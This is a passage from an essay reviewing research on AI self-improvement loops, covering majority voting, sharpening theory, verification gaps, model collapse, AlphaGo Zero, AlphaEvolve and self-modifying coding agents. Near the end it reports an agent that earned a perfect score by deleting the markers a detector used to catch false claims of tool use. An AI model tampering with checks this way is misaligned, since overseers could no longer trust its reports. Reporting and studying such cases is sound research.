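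The system used a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each attempt at a move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the rules of the puzzle, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system made several calls for the same move and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. It also threw away badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because the model's reasoning tended to be muddled when its answers were long.

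Voting works so well because each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds. If one call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, then

P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer that leads by one vote has odds of 999 to 1 of being right. With a lead of three votes, the odds are 999³ to 1, or almost a billion to one. The chance of finishing the puzzle is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of 1,048,575, the number of steps.

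| Error rate of a single call | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

With a lead of eight, even the model that errs once in ten calls would have a 98% chance of finishing. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which in theory takes a little over three million calls. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of three gives a 95% chance of success on about 51 million steps, and a lead of four gives the same chance on about 51 billion.

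The small size of the steps matters as much as the voting. Two calls that each make 1,000 moves will seldom agree on all of them, so the system would need many more samples before any answer gained a lead. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would cost more than 10,000 times as much to run with 1,000 moves per call as with one.

All of this assumes that mistakes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs of the model never failed on the same one, which supports the assumption. But in the full run, one step took 18 rounds of votes before the right answer pulled ahead, because the model repeatedly misread which disk was on top of a peg. A slightly higher rate of misreading would have made the run fail. If the model is right on some step only 40% of the time and always makes the same error, raising the required lead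 from three votes to ten cuts the right answer's chance of winning from 23% to less than 2%. Longer tasks are also likely to contain more of these odd steps, so the calculated figure of 51 billion is not a forecast.

Voting therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer and does not provide an outside check. The search for rare ideas that Christiano proposed has the opposite effect, because it succeeds if one worker in 1,000 has the right idea and someone recognises it. The same idea would win a lead-by-three vote against a single rival answer about once in a billion times.

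The prompt also included the method for solving the puzzle. The model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Anyone who follows this rule solves the puzzle, even without understanding why it works, so each call was in effect one of Yudkowsky's clerks. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate execution (following a plan) from insight (finding one), and they claim only the former. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that small errors must end long chains of reasoning, but it is not evidence about discovery. Since nobody trained a new model on the results, it tests amplification without distillation.

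In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues did let the system find its own plan. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on the parts until they were easy enough to solve directly. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy, both better than a single call. This is much closer to HCH, because the model itself generates the questions for its copies. But ways to split up multiplication have been in textbooks for centuries. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that do not decompose, or whose decomposition is impractical to find. For an unsolved problem, the best split may well be unusual, and a system that chooses its splits by vote would tend to reject it.

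## The view that the rounds only sharpen what is already there

On the view most opposed to Christiano's, every loop in which a model judges its own work has the same limitation as voting. Such a loop only moves probability towards good answers the model could already produce, which is usually called sharpening, and after a few rounds the model has nothing left to gain. The claim does not cover games or program search, because they have an outside check. Whether reinforcement learning with checked answers also mostly sharpens is a separate dispute.

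### The model's own top answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) turned this view into a theorem in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They start from the fact that a language model can score a given answer much more easily than it can find the highest-scoring one. In their theory, the score is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A model writes one word at a time, and the most likely opening may not lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts a geometry problem with algebra 60% of the time and then splits evenly among three solutions, which gives each of them 20%. It starts with a diagram 40% of the time and then continues the same way nine times in ten, which gives that solution 36%. Taking the most likely option at each step leads to algebra, although the diagram solution is the model's most likely answer.

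Sharpening trains the model to give its top answer almost every time. The simplest method is a loop like Sun and colleagues', in which the model trains on the answers it scores highest. Write y*(x) for the base model's top answer to question x. Huang and colleagues call the new model (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P over questions x [ the new model gives y*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

In words, the new model reliably gives the base model's top answer on all but a small fraction ε of questions. The definition does not require that answer, y*(x), to be correct. If the base model's top answers are right on 70% of questions, a perfectly sharpened model is also right on 70%. Another round with the same scores changes nothing, because the model already gives those answers.

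The cost of getting there depends on how often the base model produces its top answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / (the base model's probability of y*(x))

For a single question, this is the average number of attempts needed to get the top answer, about 2.8 for the diagram solution. A few hard questions can dominate the average across questions. If the top answer has a probability of 50% on 99 questions and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs at least about C / ε² samples times a term for the model's complexity, ignoring logarithmic factors. The simple method comes close to this minimum. Halving the fraction of questions that remain unsharpened can therefore take four times as many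 samples.

If the model draws more answers only on the questions that need them, halving ε doubles the total number of answers needed instead of quadrupling it. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately tries unfamiliar answers can avoid the dependence on C if the model's structure is simple enough. Both methods reach the target with fewer answers, but the target is still the model's own top answer.

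Huang and colleagues also tried sharpening on real models. They drew 50 answers per question from seven models on a range of tasks and took the answer with the highest probability. This always beat a single random answer and often beat choosing the likeliest word at each step. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 answers. Drawing more sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because short answers tend to have higher probabilities and leave no room for working. Training on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, by a relative 19% on competition mathematics but only 2% on school word problems. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they are probably a little high.

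In the same experiments, the 50 answers almost always included a correct one. Guessing could explain this on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, but the 50 answers to the mathematics problems also almost always included a correct one. The models could produce far more correct answers than they could pick out, so they were limited by their judgement.

### New facts and new consequences

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own outputs. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, appears to rule it out. If a model's outputs depend only on the model, and a new model learns only from those outputs, then

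I(world; new model) ≤ I(world; old model)

where I measures how much knowing one thing narrows down the other. A model that learns only from itself is like a tax adviser locked in her office with her own notes, who cannot find out that a tax rate changed yesterday.

The adviser could still discover that two rules she already knows combine to exempt her client. The inequality counts this as no gain because it measures information for a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader would immediately know that the factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97, and would know every theorem that follows from a set of axioms. A reader with limited computing power has to work these out. Huang and colleagues make this reply themselves, arguing that self-improvement extracts knowledge the model already holds in a form that is hard to use, so the gain is computational. *A Theory of Usable Information Under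 Computational Constraints* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a measure of information for readers with limited computing power, under which computation can create information.

This reply seems right, so the information argument sets no practical limit in mathematics, where a few axioms have endless consequences. The argument does set a firm limit on facts about the world. But a model that could reach new consequences by thinking may not do so. Thinking also produces false conclusions, and without an outside check the model has only its own judgement to tell them from true ones.

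### How much a model's judgement is worth

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the value of that judgement. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f. A judge gives each answer y to question x a weight w(x, y), for example 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The filtered model, f_w, gives each answer with a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(x, y). The generation–verification gap is then

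gap = J(f_w) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 15 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score, here 15/40 or 37.5%. A round of training raises accuracy by at least the gap minus the copying loss. These two quantities also set the floor in the 4% example.

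Song and colleagues estimated the gap for several families of models by drawing 128 answers to each question and having a model judge each one. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the computation originally used to train the model, so larger models gain more from a round. When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and improved only the model that wrote the answers, the gap shrank because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. The same happens in a training loop unless the judge improves as quickly as the answers do.

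The results on different tasks fit the distinction between facts and consequences. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model tested, although the largest answered 41% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 from about 9% to 26%, while smaller versions gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. A computer program can easily check a finished sudoku, but the smaller models apparently couldn't do so reliably, which left them no way to improve themselves on the task.

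### Why the gains stop after two or three rounds

Song and colleagues then ran the whole loop on school word problems, with models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate regardless of model size. They attribute this to a lack of new information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models still made mistakes that more careful reasoning would have corrected.

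The earlier example suggests a more specific cause, which is that the judge repeats its mistakes. If its mistakes were random each time, every round would double the odds of a right answer, and accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, 86%, 92% and on towards 100%. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the first round removes every answer it would reject. In the second round it accepts all the remaining answers, right and wrong, so accuracy stays at 75%.

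Real judges fall between these extremes. One of Song and colleagues' methods scored an answer by the probability the model gave to the label "Correct", which is the same each time the same model scores that answer. With this method, the gap vanished after one round. It lasted longer when the judge first wrote out its reasoning, which varies between attempts. This is what the example predicts, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

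Some of the ceiling comes from the method of judging, since different methods make different mistakes. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points on the word problems, and accepting only answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.7. Some of the apparent improvement also comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than the filtered answers they had learned from, because they had also learned to write their answers in the format the test required.

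### Losing the rare answers

The loop also made the models' answers less varied. Pass@k rose with each round for small k but fell for large k, so the trained model solved fewer problems than its predecessor when both had many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare answers that were correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. Ten attempts include the right answer 97% of the time. If the model also scores the common wrong answer highest, perfect sharpening makes it give that answer every time, so extra attempts don't help. This is especially a problem for Christiano's plan to search through many people's ideas for a rare good one, because earlier rounds may have removed it.

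Variety can disappear even when nobody selects the answers. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that rare material disappeared first. Chance alone can cause this. If one answer in 100 is unusual, and the next model learns from 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them is unusual. Once the unusual answer is gone, later models cannot get it back. After 100 such rounds, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ falls, on average, to 37% of what it was.

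Keeping the original data prevents collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding new data to everything collected before. In a simple regression problem, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only 1/n² of the first round's error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65 times the first round's error. Developers normally mix human-written text with generated text, so collapse in its original form is avoidable and is a poor argument that self-improvement must fail. But keeping old data only prevents decline, and doesn't help a model recognise a rare correct answer.

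### Repeated self-distillation

Repeated training sometimes helps even without a judge. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) studies rounds in which a new model trains on a blend of the old model's predictions and the original data. Both models are the same size, so the improvement doesn't come from a larger teacher. The paper uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, because it can be solved exactly. In favourable cases with 100 independent inputs, 100 rounds reduce the avoidable part of the error to about a hundredth of what ordinary training leaves.

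This large gain comes from handling noise better. The baseline, ridge regression, is a standard method that shrinks its estimates to avoid fitting random errors in the data. It has only one setting for the amount of shrinkage, although some patterns in the data may be mostly signal and others mostly noise. Each round of self-distillation adds another adjustable setting. If the data contain r independent patterns, r rounds are enough to choose the right amount of shrinkage for each. Pareek and colleagues prove that further rounds bring no improvement, but the result after r rounds can be much better than after one.

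This result is a counterexample to the idea that rounds without new data must be almost worthless, but it is weaker evidence about models that learn only from themselves. That is because the original data remain in every round, and Pareek and colleagues choose the blends by testing on separate data, which is an outside check. They also assume that the true signal lies entirely in the strongest pattern. In earlier work they cite, Mobahi and colleagues studied models that learn only from their predecessors' predictions and found that a few rounds helped but further rounds did harm.

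### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studied self-modification without any training. Six language models could rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each began with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared itself finished. In one of the three conditions, Stroganov asked the models to make a better version of themselves and let them decide what "better" meant.

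In one run, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, went through 101 versions of a prompt without declaring that it had finished. The prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words, but in a typical step nearly a third of its distinct words were new. In one step the model changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement.

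Stroganov then used the old and new prompts to generate new answers to the models' own test questions. The same model compared the answers without being told which prompt had produced each one. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
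| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably detect a difference from any of the sampled changes, and GPT-5.1 more often made its answers worse. Claude Opus 4.5 did improve, but most of the gains for the two Claude models came from the first version, which replaced an empty prompt. Their six later changes had mixed results. Opus rejected 72% of its own drafts across all three conditions, while GPT-4o rejected 4%, so part of the difference may come from how readily each model accepts a change.

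This evidence is suggestive at best. The comparisons are few, each uses a single answer per prompt, and a model may fail to notice a real improvement in its own work. The newest of these models date from late 2025. A system prompt also can't change a model nearly as much as training can.

### Knights and Knaves

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, ran a better-controlled test that involved training and used puzzles with known answers. In these Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. Adding people makes a puzzle harder. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so the researchers could compare a model that judged its own answers with one whose answers they checked against the solutions.

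Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters. It wrote eight answers to each puzzle, judged each answer 16 times, and then trained to prefer answers it had mostly judged right over those it had mostly judged wrong. In the runs below, it trained only on puzzles with two or three people.

| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
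| One self-judged round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 74.2% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round with correct marking | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One self-judged round, then one with correct marking | 82.4% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

About three quarters of the self-judged gain came in the first round. The small gain in the third round is doubtful because it appeared with only one of the four settings tried for how strict the judge should be. The other three did worse than stopping after two rounds.

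Accuracy on the hardest puzzles roughly doubled even though the model had not trained on them, so some of the improvement carried over. But the model need not have learned a new way of reasoning. If each person in a puzzle adds an equal, independent chance of a slip, the improvement on small puzzles alone would raise accuracy on seven-person puzzles by a factor of about 1.7, compared with the actual factor of 1.9. Self-judged training on puzzles with four or five people also left accuracy on the hardest puzzles at about 20%, while correct marking at that stage raised it to about 30%.

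Over the three rounds, pass@32 on the puzzles rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, as the sharpening view predicts. This measure is less informative than it looks, because a six-person puzzle has only 64 possible solutions and 32 random guesses would include the right one 40% of the time. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where guessing helps less, single-attempt accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 rose only from 93.8% to 94.0%, though it had little room to improve.

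In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the base model's scores stay fixed, but in Qi and colleagues' experiment, the judge improved along with the model. On a sample of 100 answers, half of them correct, the judge's accuracy rose from 55% to 72% after one round, mainly because it rejected more of the wrong ones. A better judge can select better answers, which may in turn produce a better judge, so the base model's top answers need not limit how far the model can improve. For the 4B model, this effect was too weak to keep the loop going beyond two or three rounds.

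Self-improvement may work better in larger models. Qi and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own solutions, then learn from cases in which the judge rejected one version and accepted the next. A 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% this way, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with correct marking. A 1-billion-parameter model, whose judge was right only 51% of the time, did not improve. This trend with size is the best evidence in these experiments against an early ceiling. However, the 12B model matched only one round of correct marking, and the 4B model gained almost seven more points when it had two such rounds on progressively harder puzzles. Qi and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

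Outside the puzzles, the gains were smaller. After self-judged training on 20,000 questions, many of which had no answer a program could check, the 4B model gained 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on problems about tables, and lost 0.2 on school word problems. Doubling the training data brought little further benefit, and some scores fell. Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge could not tell plausible reasoning from correct reasoning.

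On the puzzles, by contrast, the 4B model still had a lot to learn after its self-judged rounds. A second self-judged round added 2.6 points to its overall accuracy, while a round with correct marking at the same stage added 12.5. Both rounds used the same small puzzles and differed only in who marked the answers.

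## The view that an outside check keeps the loop finding new things

If progress depends heavily on how answers are marked, a loop should keep improving for much longer when the marking doesn't depend on the model. Supporters of this view can point to game programs whose strategies surprised experts, and to a system that improved on published results in mathematics. In these cases, the rules of a game or a scoring program determined which attempts were good.

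### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started from random play and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then looks ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates as likely or that have gone well in earlier simulations, until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. The search favors the moves it has explored most, which are usually much stronger than the network's first choice.

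The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules decide the winner. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the result the network predicted, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, and p(a) is the network's. (There is also a small penalty on large weights.) The second term is distillation, because it trains the network to imitate the search. The first term brings in the outside check, the game's result, which supplies only one bit per game. The improved network then guides the next search. A new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between the two.

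After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the resulting program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
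| AlphaGo Master (2017), which also learned from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 of its 100 games against AlphaGo Master, close to the 87% that the usual formula predicts from its rating lead. Distillation had made its network, without any search, almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion two years earlier by searching on 176 graphics processors.

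Progress still slowed. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes each round as a small improvement, and its graph of the 40-day run rises steeply for a few days and then flattens. The program reached AlphaGo Master's level after about three weeks. The last 19 days added only about 300 Elo points, while the first three days had added several thousand. But a 300-point lead still means winning about 85% of games against the three-week-old version. Perfect play sets an upper limit, but the graph doesn't show how close the program came to it.

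Search still added 2,130 points to the finished network, so amplification had not stopped working by then. Some of that gain came from giving the players five seconds per move instead of the 0.4 used in training, but the program was clearly far from the fixed point at which search no longer changes its moves. Distillation was probably the tighter limit. Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same self-play games, and one design change added over 600 points while another added about 600 more. Because the games were the same, all of that gain came from better distillation.

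### Whether this was new insight

The base model here played at random, which makes the equal-resources test easy to apply. If one legal move in 25 is good enough at each of 100 turns, a random player would get through the game about once in 10^140 attempts, so the trained program is not just a faster version of random play. A long enough search could in principle have found the same moves without any training, since the rules of Go determine the best move in every position. But earlier search programs reached only strong amateur level, even with a lot of hand-written Go knowledge.

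AlphaGo Zero also went beyond what people knew. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners meet in their first lessons.

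Its successor, AlphaZero, applied the method to other games. It reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) gives its score against the chess program Stockfish as 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of only about 100 Elo points. When most games end in draws, results alone are a poor measure of further improvement. Each network also learned only one game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

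Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn from what AlphaZero had found. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines its search had considered, and defined a concept as a pattern of activity in the network that was stronger all along the chosen line. They kept a concept only if a few example positions could teach it to a much earlier version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

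Four leading grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. They could not calculate any faster after the lesson, so the improvement did not come from speed. This is the best reason to think that AlphaZero's strength includes ideas as well as computation.

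However, the experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for strange moves. They also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight scores rose, three stayed level and two fell, which implies an error of at least 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain still looks real but is less certain.

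AlphaZero's ideas mostly recombine familiar ones. In one puzzle, it moves a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreats the bishop. Many players know that manoeuvre, but here it brings no immediate gain and instead makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In Boden's terms, this is combination and exploration within the rules of chess, which a game program cannot change. Grandmasters did not always give up their habits after the lessons. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, mentions some who wrote AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

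Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for a similar effect among Go professionals. They used a strong Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made better moves and more often played moves that had not been seen before. These new moves were also more closely associated with good play than earlier new moves had been. Some of this change may come from memorised openings. The program used to assess the moves was also the same kind that players were studying, so imitating its play would count as improvement. However, the change appeared across far more players than the four grandmasters.

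### Mistakes that self-play never meets

Superhuman Go programs have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that learns largely as AlphaGo Zero did. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. The opponent led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without a computer's help.

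The flaw is hard to train away. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the ring.

The rules of Go would have scored these mistakes correctly every time, but self-play rarely produced the positions in which they mattered. A situation that arises in one self-play game in 100 million has about a 75% chance of never occurring in 29 million games. Two copies of the same network also make the same misjudgements. If both rate the ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and no game's result corrects the error. A program's rating can therefore keep rising for weeks while a serious error remains.

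This is a limit on what an outside check can do, but it isn't evidence of a general ceiling. The adversary learned from the same rules, but its different aim led it to different positions, where it found the flaw. A loop with an exact check still needs something to steer it towards its own mistakes, and self-play does this only for mistakes the loop can already exploit.

### Searching for programs

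A loop with an outside check can work without training the model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, puts it into a prompt with earlier attempts and their scores, and asks a Gemini language model for an edit. It runs and scores the edited program, then adds it to the database so that later prompts can include it.

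Gemini does not change during this process, so AlphaEvolve performs amplification without distillation. The database partly substitutes for distillation, since new attempts start from good earlier ones. But it only holds programs for one problem, and the model has learned nothing that would help with the next.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but one, with 47, was for arithmetic with only 0 and 1, and others can't be reused on the blocks of a larger matrix. The new method can be reused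 on these blocks, so the saving compounds. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, using the new method at six levels takes about 12% fewer multiplications than using the 49-multiplication one. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists a later variant that doesn't need complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by making a series of 15 edits to a program that searches for such methods. A program scored higher if it reached a lower number of multiplications, or if it reached its lowest number from more of its random starts. A program that was only more reliable could therefore score higher and become the basis for the next edit.

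Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics that each involve finding an object with some property as large or as small as possible. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched answers may already be the best possible. Some of the improvements are very small, such as lowering the best known value on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Within a single problem, the early search programs made large gains from a random start and the later ones made fine adjustments.

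These results are new to mathematics, which complicates the claim that a model can only refine what it already knows. An unchanged model could reach unpublished answers when it had a program to score its attempts and a record of earlier ones to build on. The particular model may not matter very much, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. However, Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with stronger models, so better proposals still help when the check stays the same.

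### Agents that rewrite their own code

A search over programs can include the program that makes the edits. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The system starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, an agent from an archive of earlier versions reads records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

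After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an average gain of 0.375 points per iteration. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, or about 0.2 points per iteration. The best agent's ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, as self-improvement requires. However, the evidence comes from few runs, because a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

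The language model stayed fixed throughout, and most of what the system found were better ways to use it. The winning changes included tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best, which is the simplest form of amplification. Zhang and colleagues say that the model's own abilities limit the system. The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the run, the original agent solved 19.0% of the software problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the improvement was much smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

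Some of the improvement was specific to the test. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems used in the search, but only 30.7% on the full set. Improvements also transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. An agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as one that evolved on Polyglot itself. An agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

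Later systems change parts of the procedure that Zhang and colleagues left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well whole families of agents perform, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a problem, so it has no separate iterations over which to measure a gain. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit its own editing procedure, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this design with gains in several fields. Making more of the procedure editable removes some limits that people built in, but the loop still needs its tests to identify improvements.

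### What the loop needs in order to continue

These systems had a check that was easy to run, some credit for partial progress, and a target that changed as they improved, but only the game programs had all three in full.

| System | Check | What keeps the problem hard | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | An opponent that improves at the same rate | Winning more often |
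| AlphaEvolve | A scoring program | The best score so far | A slightly better score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tests of the agent's code | Little, because the problems are fixed | Solving one more problem |

A loop can make fewer attempts when each check takes more time or computing. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games had been a day-long experiment, 1,000 laboratories would have needed 79 years to run them. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, so it can use about 100 hours of computing to check each one. Novikov and colleagues still exclude tasks that require manual experiments from its scope.

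Small errors in the check become more serious as real improvements become rarer. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad proposal in 1,000. When one proposal in 100 is a real improvement, about 91% of those that pass are real. When only one in 100,000 is a real improvement, the figure falls to 1%, and the loop mostly accumulates mistakes. A slightly faulty check can therefore work well for many rounds and then limit further progress. The problem is worse if the system can tamper with the check. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

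Self-play automatically keeps the difficulty right. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, whereas the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries only 0.08 bits. A fixed set of problems becomes less informative as the system solves more of them, so someone has to supply harder ones. AlphaEvolve may stop improving on a problem because it has already found the best possible answer.

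Even an exact check may be of little use if it gives no partial credit. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is complete, but if every attempt at a famous conjecture fails, it gives the loop no way to tell which attempts came closer. Language models trained on checked answers have the same difficulty with any problem they never solve. People can sometimes break the conjecture into lemmas that the checker can confirm separately, but they have to know which lemmas will be useful.

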